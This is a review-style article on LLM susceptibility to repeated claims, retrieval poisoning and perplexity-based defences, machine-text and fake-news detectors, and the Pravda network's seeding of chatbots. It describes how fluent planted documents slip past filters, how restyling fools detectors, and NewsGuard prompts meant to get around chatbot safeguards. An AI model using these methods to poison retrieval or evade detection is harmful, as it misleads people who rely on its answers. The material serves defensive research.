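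Reasoning did not clearly help. When Naphade asked the models to reason step by step, the average probability of "yes" changed by less than half a percentage point. This is a weak test because the models had already given an initial answer, and their reasoning may have served to justify it. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model designed to reason before answering, changed its answer more often than any other model when given paraphrases. Schuster and colleagues had their models answer without reasoning. Neither study included the most capable models of 2026, which might detect that several documents share one origin.

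### Testing models for the illusory truth effect

In these experiments, the repeated passages were evidence for an answer. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* instead tested GPT-3 and 1,000 people with the psychologists' method of rating single statements. In each run, the model rated 32 statements, for example on how interesting they were. It then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. The second prompt included the model's earlier ratings because GPT-3 otherwise kept no record of them.

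The researchers described the effect of repetition with a straight line:

repeated rating = new rating + offset + tilt × (new rating − 3.5)

The offset, which is the rise for a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, was 0.54 points for GPT-3 and 0.26 for people. The tilt was negative for both, at −0.18 and −0.15, so repetition raised the ratings of doubtful statements most. By this formula, a statement that GPT-3 would have rated 2 without repetition gained 0.81 points, while one it would have rated 5 gained 0.27. Repetition did not raise ratings for interest, sentiment or importance, so the effect was specific to truth.

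There was no increase when the first task was also to judge truth, which again matches the results in people. For GPT-3, this may be because its earlier rating was in the prompt and it could repeat it.

The same 100 statements gave much less uniform results in newer models. In the experiment for *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, four models each played the part of a social media user. A model scrolled through five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed, and then rated that post and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows the average difference between repeated and new statements:

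| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma responded to repetition as people do, with a large increase in ratings that was greatest for truth. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every scale, with the largest increase for importance, a pattern the researchers classify as a general effect of exposure. Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on every other scale. Repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, and it lowered the model's ratings of how interesting the statements were.

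Qwen rated repeated claims a full point truer. Whether this is an illusory truth effect or a general effect of exposure matters to psychologists, but less to someone who relies on the model's verdict. The other posts in the feeds accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statements themselves.

GPT-5-nano's result is encouraging, but the model is small, and results for larger OpenAI models are mixed. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* cites one study in which GPT-4o resisted repeated false information and another in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion. A discussion supplies arguments as well as repetition, so the second study does not show that repetition alone caused the shift.

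A model that passes a rating test can still fail when it has to choose between conflicting passages. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of Schuster's 13 models. Showing it a post five times raised the post's truth rating by only 0.10 points, but a second copy of a table made it favour a social media user over a government agency. These experiments did not test GPT-5-nano on conflicting passages, so its lack of a truth effect may not carry over to them.

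### Is likelihood the mechanism?

The repetition experiments varied how often a claim appeared in the prompt but did not measure perplexity. Likelihood is still a plausible mechanism for the effect of repetition. Repetition does not change a passage's likelihood when a model scores it alone, but a claim is usually easier to predict after earlier copies in the prompt. This higher conditional likelihood might make the model more inclined to accept the claim.

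The differences between models suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. In the social media test, five earlier appearances should have made a post more predictable to all four models, but truth ratings rose by about a point in two of them and hardly changed in the others. If likelihood matters, something else must determine how much it affects a model's judgment, perhaps post-training. Models might also count each copy as separate support for a claim, or give more weight to whatever fills more of the prompt.

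Denials could help separate these explanations. As the early fact-checkers showed, evidence that contradicts a claim can make the claim's words more predictable. Researchers could give a model several passages that deny a claim in nearly the same words, then measure both the claim's conditional likelihood and the model's verdict. If the denials made the model more likely to accept the claim, that would suggest likelihood was driving the verdict. If they made it more likely to reject the claim, the model would be responding to what the passages assert, even if it still counted copies of one passage as separate evidence.

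## Perplexity filters against planted documents

Anyone who can add text to the collection a RAG system searches can deliberately mislead it, and many systems search the open web, wikis or customer reviews. One early defence is based on the assumption that planted text reads oddly. A language model computes the perplexity of each retrieved document, and the system drops any document above a threshold before the answering model receives it.

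Raising the perplexity threshold keeps more honest documents but also lets more planted ones through. In an invented example with 1,000 honest documents and 10 planted ones, a threshold of 50 might remove 100 honest documents and 9 planted ones, while a threshold of 100 might remove 10 honest and 6 planted. Defenders often score documents they believe to be honest and set the threshold so that only 1% of those documents exceed it. If later documents are similar, the filter will remove about 1% of the honest ones, but the share of planted documents it misses depends on text the defender hasn't seen.

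### Garbled text in 2024

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, tested the filter on documents designed to stop a RAG system from answering particular questions. They used Llama 2 to score about 680 planted documents and 250 honest ones that the system retrieved for the same questions. Average perplexity was 15.9 for the honest documents and 290.6 for the planted ones. With high perplexity as the sign of a planted document, the AUC was 0.95. (The paper prints 0.05, apparently because it scores the two groups the other way round.)

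The filter succeeded because the planted documents were largely gibberish. They made the system reply that it lacked information or that an answer would be unsafe, but they didn't assert anything false, so the filter was detecting odd wording rather than falsehood. Shafran and colleagues also tried fluent planted documents, which had normal perplexity but were much less effective at blocking answers.

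### Fluent text

Planted text that reads fluently defeats the filter, as *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports for text in an ordinary clinical style. Fluent documents have also become more effective. In April 2026, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, described fluent planted documents that led three open models to give vague answers to roughly 80% to 98% of questions, depending on the model and the subject. The team compared their perplexity with that of honest documents:

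| Questions | Average perplexity, honest | Average perplexity, planted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| Multi-hop (combining several facts) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| Financial | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

The averages can be misleading because a few very unusual honest documents raise them. On general questions, the planted documents had a much lower average perplexity, but the AUC shows that perplexity could almost never tell the two groups apart. On multi-hop questions, the averages were nearly equal, yet the planted document had higher perplexity than the honest one in 76% of pairs. Even on multi-hop questions, Zhang and colleagues found that any useful threshold would remove many honest documents.

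On financial questions, the planted document was more predictable than the honest one in about 80% of pairs, so the usual filter, which drops high-perplexity documents, would remove honest documents first. A reversed filter, which drops documents with unusually low perplexity, would still remove some honest ones. If its threshold were the score of a randomly chosen planted document, it would remove, on average, half of the planted documents and a fifth of the honest ones. The honest documents removed would be the most clearly and conventionally written. Zhang and colleagues call these the most reliable, but perplexity can't be used to establish that. The reversed filter would also do worse than guessing on multi-hop questions, where planted text tended to be less predictable than honest text.

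These documents made answers vague, not false. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested passages that assert false answers. They scored documents with GPT-2 and set the threshold at the level that 1% of honest documents exceeded in a calibration sample. They also calculated how many planted passages the filter would miss if it could remove 5% of honest documents:

| Subject | Planted passages missed at the filter's threshold | Missed if 5% of honest documents are lost |
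|---|---|---|
| General | 100% | 80.9% |
| Medical | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Financial | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 55.1% | 39.2% |

On the general questions, the filter missed every planted passage even though the AUC was 0.773. The AUC compares planted passages with random legitimate documents, but the threshold depends on the legitimate documents with the highest perplexity. If 1% of legitimate pages are lists or badly scanned tables, they can raise the threshold above the perplexity of every planted passage.

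The good medical result may not carry over to real attacks. Kumar and Sahaym produced the medical passages themselves, whereas the general ones came from an earlier team's published attack. They attribute the difference in results to the collections and to how the passages were generated. Each test also used only 40 questions.

### Comparing the halves of a document

Averaging over a whole document can hide an odd passage. In October 2025, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, proposed RAGuard, which splits each document into two parts and computes two scores:

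difference = ln perplexity(first part) − ln perplexity(second part)

maximum = the larger of the two log-perplexities

Suppose the halves of a document are equally long and have perplexities of 12 and 48. The perplexity of the whole is about 24, which might look normal. The difference in log perplexity between the halves is −1.39, because the second half's perplexity is four times the first's. The maximum is meant to catch documents in which both halves are unusual, since their difference could be close to zero.

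RAGuard computes the same scores for 1,000 random texts from the database to decide what counts as unusual. It rejects the null hypothesis that a document is honest if the difference is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample, or if the maximum is in the highest 2.5%. Using percentiles means RAGuard doesn't have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve. A separate test removes documents that are suspiciously similar to the question. Each of the four cut-offs should catch about 2.5% of honest documents, so together they should remove at most 10%.

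RAGuard also retrieves 15 documents instead of the usual five, so that some remain after filtering. The table compares it with a filter that uses the perplexity of the whole document. The planted passages asserted false answers, and the false alarms are honest documents removed when there was no attack:

| Questions | Missed, whole document | Missed, RAGuard | False alarms, whole document | False alarms, RAGuard |
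|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 40.7% | 3.8% | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| Web searches | 41.6% | 7.6% | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| Multi-hop | 58.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 6.3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, RAGuard would remove an average of 0.6 honest documents from each set of 15. Answers in the tests remained almost always correct, but the loss could matter when only one or two documents answer a question.

Perplexity accounts for only part of the method's success. Without the similarity test, the two perplexity scores missed 10.7% of planted passages on general questions, 35.0% on web searches and 29.5% on multi-hop questions. The web-search results are also inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues report that the full method caught 92.4% of planted passages, but the perplexity scores alone caught 65.0% and the similarity test alone caught 20.2%, so together they could catch at most 85.2%.

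Kumar and Sahaym built their own version of RAGuard and got weaker results. On general questions it missed 19.1% of planted passages. When they removed a surface cue that had nothing to do with the false claims, it missed 76.3%, and 93% of the edited passages still reached the search results. Across four subjects it wrongly removed about 10% of honest documents, the most its design allows. They calibrated it on at most 200 documents instead of 1,000, which may explain some of the difference in false alarms. The jump in misses is harder to explain by calibration, because the same version of the filter produced both figures.

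### Comparing answers from separate passages

Other defences rely on agreement between passages rather than fluency. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has a model answer from each group alone. A single planted passage can therefore corrupt only one of these answers, however persuasive it is. One version then extracts keywords from the answers, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps the frequent ones. The model writes its final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again.

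This limit makes it possible to prove that some answers will stay correct no matter what a fixed number of planted passages contain. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and 38% came with such a guarantee. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly, with no guarantees. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. Most of these tests assumed only one planted passage among ten. Xiang and colleagues state that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person relying on the passages couldn't find the right answer.

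In November 2026, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, measured what happens as the majority disappears. Their system retrieved five documents for each of 100 multi-hop questions and used Llama 3.1 8B to answer. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's answer:

| Defence | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted | 5 planted | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
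| None | 33% | 50% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 22% | 28% | 43% | 73% | 84% | 43% |
| ShieldRAG | 9% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 63% |

With four or five planted documents, RobustRAG was little better than no defence. It also answered fewer questions correctly when there was no attack, probably in part because multi-hop questions require combining facts from several passages, and RobustRAG processes each passage separately.

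ShieldRAG, the team's defence, also gets a separate answer from each document but doesn't count votes. It runs a new search for each candidate answer, excluding the documents that produced the candidates. A model then filters the new evidence and combines it with what it learned in training. This helps only if the collection holds more genuine evidence or the model learned about the subject in training. On general questions with five planted documents, removing the step that draws on the model's training raised the attack's success rate from 5% to 14%. Wei and colleagues planted no more than five documents per question, so a larger campaign might have filled the second search's results as well.

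*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) needs more than a simple majority of honest passages for its guarantee. It forms every group of three from eight passages and selects one that is close in meaning to more than half of the groups. One planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups free of planted text, but two leave only 20, which is less than half, so the guarantee no longer applies even though six of the eight passages are honest. When about 20% of the retrieved text was planted, attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. Responses took about 6 seconds, compared with 26 for RobustRAG. The guarantee limits how far planted text can shift the numerical summary that the answering model receives, but it doesn't ensure a correct answer.

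*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) instead keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another and gives more weight to those that rank higher in the search. Planted documents that agree with each other can pass this test. On general questions with five planted passages each, Kumar and Sahaym's version missed 93.5% of those passages and removed 45.8% of the honest documents.

Obscure subjects may have too few honest texts to form a majority. For most of the questions Cheng and colleagues used, the database had no more than five relevant honest texts. Generating a separate answer from each text doesn't solve repetition either, since ten paraphrases of one article still produce ten answers.

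### Reasons to inspect and reasons to trust

High perplexity can be a good reason to inspect a document, even though most unusual documents are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of 100,000 documents includes 100 garbled planted ones and 100 fluent planted ones. A filter flags 95% of the garbled documents and 1% of everything else. Of the 1,094 documents it flags, 96 are planted, or about 9%, compared with 0.2% of the whole collection. Checking these 1,094 documents would be far easier than checking all 100,000, but deleting them automatically would remove 998 honest documents.

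A low score isn't a matching reason to trust a document. In this example, 99 of the 100 fluent planted documents pass the filter, the same proportion as honest ones. On general questions, Kumar and Sahaym's filter similarly passed 99.5% of honest documents and all the planted ones, so passing it barely changed the odds that a document was honest. On the financial questions that Zhang and colleagues studied, documents with low perplexity were more likely to be planted.

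The same caution applies to the perplexity of the system's answer. *When Context Bites* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was more confident when its context contained planted text that contradicted the facts. Several answers sampled for the same question also agreed more closely, converging on the one the attacker wanted.

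## Detecting fluent machine-written misinformation

Filters that look for planted documents usually treat predictable text, which has low perplexity, as safe. Programs that detect machine-written text treat it as suspicious, because language models' own writing tends to have low perplexity. A plainly worded article could therefore pass the first kind of filter and fail the second because it is predictable.

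In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) measured how well low perplexity identifies machine-written text. They collected questions that both people and a language model had answered, and matched the answers for length. Low perplexity identified the model's answers with an AUC of about 0.91. A filter for garbled text, which flags high perplexity instead, would have scored about 0.09.

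### Grover and the traces of sampling

Machine text is sometimes less predictable than human text. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes a whole news article from details such as a headline and the name of a website. When Grover picked each word at random according to its own probabilities, its articles had higher perplexity than human ones, and the gap grew as the articles got longer. An occasional odd word took the text further from anything in the training data, which made later words odder too.

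Developers usually prevent this by restricting the choice to the most probable words, such as those that together hold 96% of the probability. This lowers perplexity but leaves another trace. If people choose a word from the excluded 4% about 4% of the time, the chance that a 100-word human passage contains no such word is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. A passage of that length with no excluded words is therefore suspicious, even if each word looks normal.

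Zellers and colleagues trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and a similar number of human-written ones. The best existing detector was 73% accurate, while one built from Grover reached 92%. Detector size explains part of this gap, which was smaller among detectors with about 355 million parameters. On articles from the largest Grover model, the Grover-based detector of that size scored 79.5% and the GPT-2-based one scored 70.1%.

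People also rated articles from propaganda websites, and the average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3 when Grover rewrote them. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the result is better evidence of how the style came across than of whether people believed the articles.

The detection test counted all machine-written articles as fake and all human-written ones as real, so the detectors were learning to tell whether a machine or a person had written an article. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that the detectors relied mainly on "distributional features rather than evidence".

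### DetectGPT and probability curvature

A low perplexity score can also come from a common topic or simple vocabulary. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by comparing each passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text should be near a local peak of probability, and most small changes should lower that probability. Changes to human text may raise or lower its probability.

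The method has three steps, which *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a more efficient successor, calls perturb, score and compare:

1. A second model replaces short spans of the passage, about 15% of its words, and repeats this to produce many variants.
2. The suspected source model computes the log-probability of the original and of each variant.
3. The program subtracts the variants' average from the original's score and divides the result by the variants' standard deviation. A large value suggests that the source model wrote the passage.

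Before the division, the score for a passage x with k variants is

d(x) = log p(x) − [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_k)] / k

Suppose a machine-written paragraph has a log-probability of −200 and its variants average −212, while a human-written paragraph has a log-probability of −260 and its variants average −261. Their scores are the differences, 12 and 1. If the standard deviation is 4 in both cases, dividing by it gives 3 and 0.25.

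The link to curvature is easiest to see with a function f of one variable. For a small step h,

f(x) − [f(x + h) + f(x − h)] / 2 ≈ −½ h² f″(x)

At a peak, the second derivative f″ is negative, so the left-hand side is positive. Mitchell and colleagues showed that d(x) approximates the same quantity in many dimensions, provided the variants differ from x by small changes in meaning and opposite changes are equally likely.

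DetectGPT was tested on text from five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. On news articles, its average AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.83 for log-probability alone. On stories, the averages were 0.97 and 0.95. On the largest model's versions of Wikipedia passages, DetectGPT's AUC was only 0.79. The method works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, but some models, such as ChatGPT, did not provide them.

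### Current detectors and their false alarms

Classifiers trained on labelled examples do better on text that resembles those examples. Baidya and colleagues trained several that had AUCs of at least 0.994 on the kind of text they were trained on, but every one did worse on a different kind. The machine text came from ChatGPT and other older models, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

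Commercial detectors now raise few false alarms on text written without AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports very low false-alarm rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT's release, though GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found no false alarms on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after an AI had lightly edited those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Both detectors missed over 96% of machine-written abstracts that had been reworded by software designed to evade detection.

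Earlier detectors made many more mistakes, especially on text by people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

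To test whether word choice was responsible, the team had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the share that detectors flagged rose to 57%. When ChatGPT made the TOEFL essays sound more like native writing, the share flagged fell to 12%, even though it had now written part of them. Perplexity evidently reflected range of vocabulary as well as authorship. Liang and colleagues caution that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were based on GPT-2.

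Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its own false alarms differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided comparing different groups of writers. They took 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers and compared each with a version that a professional editor had corrected. The table shows false alarms on documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used:

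| Detector | What it relies on | Original | After human editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | How probable the text is | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Probability curvature | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparing two models' probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The same human edits made some detectors more likely to flag text as machine-written and others less likely. Plain likelihood was useless at its standard threshold, probably because academic prose is predictable whoever writes it. The good result for Binoculars is incomplete evidence because the study had no confirmed machine-written text and so couldn't measure misses. A detector that never flags anything would also have no false alarms. The study also had no originals by native writers, so it couldn't test whether the gap Liang's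 team found still exists.

### Authorship is not truth

Even a perfect detector of machine authorship would be a poor detector of falsehood if many honest writers use language models. In a hypothetical example, models write 400 of 1,000 articles, and 10% of these are false, compared with 5% of the 600 that people write. The detector would flag all 400 machine-written articles, of which 360 are true, and miss 30 of the 70 false articles.

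Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether style could reveal falsehood when the same model had written both the true and the false text. Grover generated answers to questions about CNN news stories, and people labelled each answer true or false. The true answers represented text from an honest user who keeps only correct answers, and the false ones represented text from a malicious user who keeps only incorrect answers.

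After training on labelled examples, a detector based on Grover distinguished true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from answer length. Any answer with at least one false statement counted as false, so false answers tended to be longer, and length alone gave 56% accuracy. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy was only 62%.

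Recognising machine-written text was easier. The same kind of detector distinguished Grover's answers from human ones with 83% accuracy, and it was 95% accurate at spotting articles to which GPT-2 had added a single sentence. But when the team reversed two statements in a *New York Times* article, the detector told altered articles from originals with 53% accuracy, close to guessing. With ten reversals, its accuracy was only 65%.

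People's language often changes when they lie, which helps style-based detectors with human writing, but a model's style doesn't depend on whether its user keeps the true sentences or the false ones. A volunteer who could consult outside sources did better at judging the CNN answers (F1 of 0.84) than one who had only the text (0.68). With one person in each condition, the size of that difference is very uncertain.

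### True news that detectors call fake

A detector trained to recognise fake news can accidentally learn to recognise machine text. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten classifiers on true and fake news written by people, and fake news written by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the classifiers caught 98% to nearly 100% of ChatGPT's fake stories but only 56% to 78% of those written by people.

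The team then had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories. The large version of RoBERTa, one of the classifiers, recognised only 24% of these as true, compared with 81% of true stories written by people. This is not surprising, because every machine-written story in its training data had been fake. Machine authorship was therefore a perfect sign of a fake story in that data, but not in a collection that included ChatGPT's paraphrases of true stories.

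Adding paraphrased true stories to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on such stories to 91%, and its accuracy on human-written fake news rose from 78% to 84%. The comparison leaves out ChatGPT's fake stories, where the old shortcut had helped, so it doesn't show whether retraining lowered its accuracy on those.

### The same false claims by people and by models

Chen and Shu (2023) found in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, that machine-written misinformation is often harder to detect than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. This looks like the opposite of what Su's team concluded.

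They began with false news that people had written and had ChatGPT produce new versions in three ways: paraphrasing an item, rewriting it to be more convincing, or expanding its opening sentences into a full article. Ten people recruited online judged each item "factual" or "nonfactual" from the text alone. They saw 100 human-written political items and 50 of each machine-written kind. GPT-4 also judged political news, along with false claims about COVID-19 and celebrity news. The table shows the percentage of false items that each identified as false:

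| Judge and subject | Human-written | Paraphrased | Rewritten to convince | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, politics | 40.7 | 38.4 | 24.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4, politics | 48.6 | 41.7 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4, COVID-19 | 52.7 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4, celebrities | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Paraphrasing barely changed the share of false items that people caught, but the other two methods roughly halved it. GPT-4 also did worse on political and COVID-19 news. It caught almost no false celebrity news, whether a person or a model had written it. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on human-written political items to 62.6%, but its score on expanded ones was only 41.6%.

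Chen and Shu's results probably conflict with Su's because Su's classifiers had seen labelled examples of ChatGPT's fake news and could learn its style. Chen and Shu's judges had no such examples, which makes them more like a reader or moderator who meets a new misinformation campaign.

Their test contained no true items, and the percentages measure how often judges said "nonfactual", so a judge who always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the rewriting made people less able to tell true from false or more willing to believe anything in that style. Su's finding that paraphrasing led classifiers to reject true news shows why rejecting true items matters as well as accepting false ones.

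The claim of equal meaning is also weaker for the expanded articles, because ChatGPT had to add new details and Chen and Shu checked meaning mainly by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The paraphrased and rewritten versions are better evidence that style alone can hide a false claim.

### Changing the style and keeping the facts

Later studies also included true articles. *MANTIS* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5-mini rewrote news articles to change their style, emotional intensity or the way they encouraged readers to share them, but not their claims. It made false stories sound more sober and true ones more sensational. Two people checked 60 pairs, some in Chinese, and agreed that the rewrite had kept the factual claims in 58.

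The table shows accuracy on political news. The last column shows the share of initially correct verdicts that at least one of the three changes overturned.

| Detector | Original | Style | Emotion | Framing | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on news | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 81.9% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 72.2% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 54.4% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no extra training | 81.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% | 62.2% | 24.7% |
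| SheepDog, trained on varied styles | 87.8% | 80.0% | 85.6% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| AdSent, trained to ignore sentiment | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 86.7% | 8.6% |
| MANTIS | 93.7% | 90.7% | 92.6% | 90.0% | 7.5% |

General-purpose models lost the most, including DeepSeek's 2026 model. The political test had only 90 articles, so differences of a few points mean little.

The MANTIS detector is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on original articles and on the rewrites that it finds hardest. For each article, the program makes six rewrites in advance. At each training step, it selects the one on which the model currently does worst and minimises

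loss = λ × loss(original) + (1 − λ) × loss(hardest rewrite)

with λ set to 0.75 for political news. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. Training on the original articles alone reduced the share of overturned verdicts from 46.2% to 11.8%, and adding the hardest rewrites reduced it to 7.5%. With randomly chosen rewrites it was 9.8%.

The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training. On rewrites from earlier research that imitated particular newspapers and tabloids, MANTIS's accuracy fell from 93.7% to between 82% and 89%. A version trained on English celebrity news was just 61% accurate on Chinese news, even before rewriting. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) also found that training on several caption styles improved accuracy, in a system that additionally checks whether a video's text and images agree.

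A detector is especially hard to use if it stays confident when a rewrite causes it to make mistakes. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on rewrites in which false stories imitated reputable outlets and true ones imitated tabloids. On one dataset, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 87% to 37% under the most damaging set of rewrites, while its average confidence stayed near 95%. Half of the articles were true, so calling everything fake would have scored 50%. At 37%, the model must have misjudged at least a quarter of the true articles and at least a quarter of the false ones.

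When Singh and colleagues rewrote both true and false articles in the same style, sensational and emotional styles harmed the models' calibration most, while neutral and objective styles changed it little. Sensational wording may have made every article look fake to the models, but the team didn't report errors separately for true and false articles. They also warn that such rewrites might make the models worse at any task, which a control test, such as identifying the articles' topics, could reveal.

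### What cheap text changes

Grover's developers estimated in 2019 that training their largest model cost $25,000, plus $10,000 to collect the data. Propagandists no longer need to train a model of their own. Singh and colleagues put the cost of restyling an article at a few cents, and Su and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT was free to use.

Su's team also cites a study of news websites between January 2022 and April 2023, which found that the number of machine-written articles grew by 79% on mainstream sites and 342% on misinformation sites. These growth rates don't show how common such articles were or how many people read them. The study also relied on a machine-text detector to count the articles, so its figures are subject to the kinds of error described above.

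An adversary can tolerate a high failure rate when each attempt costs little. At five cents each, 10,000 versions of a false story would cost $500, and a detector that caught 90% of them would still let 1,000 through. An adversary who can test versions against a public detector could evade it more often by discarding the ones it catches.

### Style or evidence

Once a fact-checker has checked a claim against evidence and found it false, the verdict applies to every article that makes the claim, however many there are, as long as a program can recognise the claim in each wording. Checking claims this way is also fair to honest users of language models, because it doesn't matter who or what wrote the sentence.

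Checking claims against evidence takes more work than judging style. A style detector like MANTIS processes an article once, while a web-searching fact-checker such as OpenFC needs several searches or page visits for a single claim, and an article may contain dozens of claims. Schuster and colleagues point out that fact-checking also requires more advanced inference, and they suggest combining it with information about who published a text and how it spread. That information is scarce in the first hours of a story, when a correction would be most useful.

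Neither *MANTIS* nor Singh's study ran an evidence-based checker on the restyled articles, so it is unknown how much accuracy one would recover. Such a checker should be less sensitive to style if it first reduces an article to short claims, but the model that extracts the claims could still make mistakes that depend on the article's wording.

Style can still help decide which articles to check first, as high perplexity can in a search for planted documents, but neither is a good reason to delete a document without checking it.

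Evidence-based checking also remains vulnerable to the repetition described earlier, because a search may return only copies of the same false story.

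## The Pravda network and claims repeated across the web

Publishing a false claim in thousands of places could make it familiar to many models, whatever its wording. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes on that scale, and researchers disagree about how much it affects chatbots.

### What the network publishes

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation campaigns, first described the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024) and counted 193 sites. The oldest 147, created from 2013 onwards, covered towns in Russia and Ukraine and carried mostly harmless local news. Another 41, for Russian speakers in Ukraine, followed in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion. Five more, with "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names, began publishing in June 2023 for readers in Western countries that supported Ukraine.

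Those five sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, or about 340 per site per day. None was original. Software copied them from Russian news agencies, pro-Russian Telegram channels and official websites, and apparently translated some automatically. One French article gave the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, as "The Column".

The network kept growing after its exposure. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported that it had expanded significantly within weeks. By February 2025 the American Sunlight Project (2025), a US nonprofit, had counted 182 domains and subdomains. It estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles a year, in dozens of languages.

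Few people read these sites. One English-language site had 955 unique visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's purpose was probably to flood language models. The low readership is consistent with that, but also with a network that wanted human readers and failed to attract them. VIGINUM thought the sites used search engine optimisation to reach a wide audience. In its tests, the French site didn't appear among Google's first results for "France Ukraine", but it was the top result for a narrow query about a Palestinian union leader.

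### A third of answers or a twentieth

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim. The "leading" prompt was a request for more details, worded as if the claim were true. The "malign" prompt was designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

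The chatbots refuted the claim in 48% of the 450 answers, gave no verdict in 18% and repeated it in 34%. An answer that repeated the claim counted as misinformation even if it also urged caution. In 56 answers, the chatbots linked directly to false stories on the network's sites.

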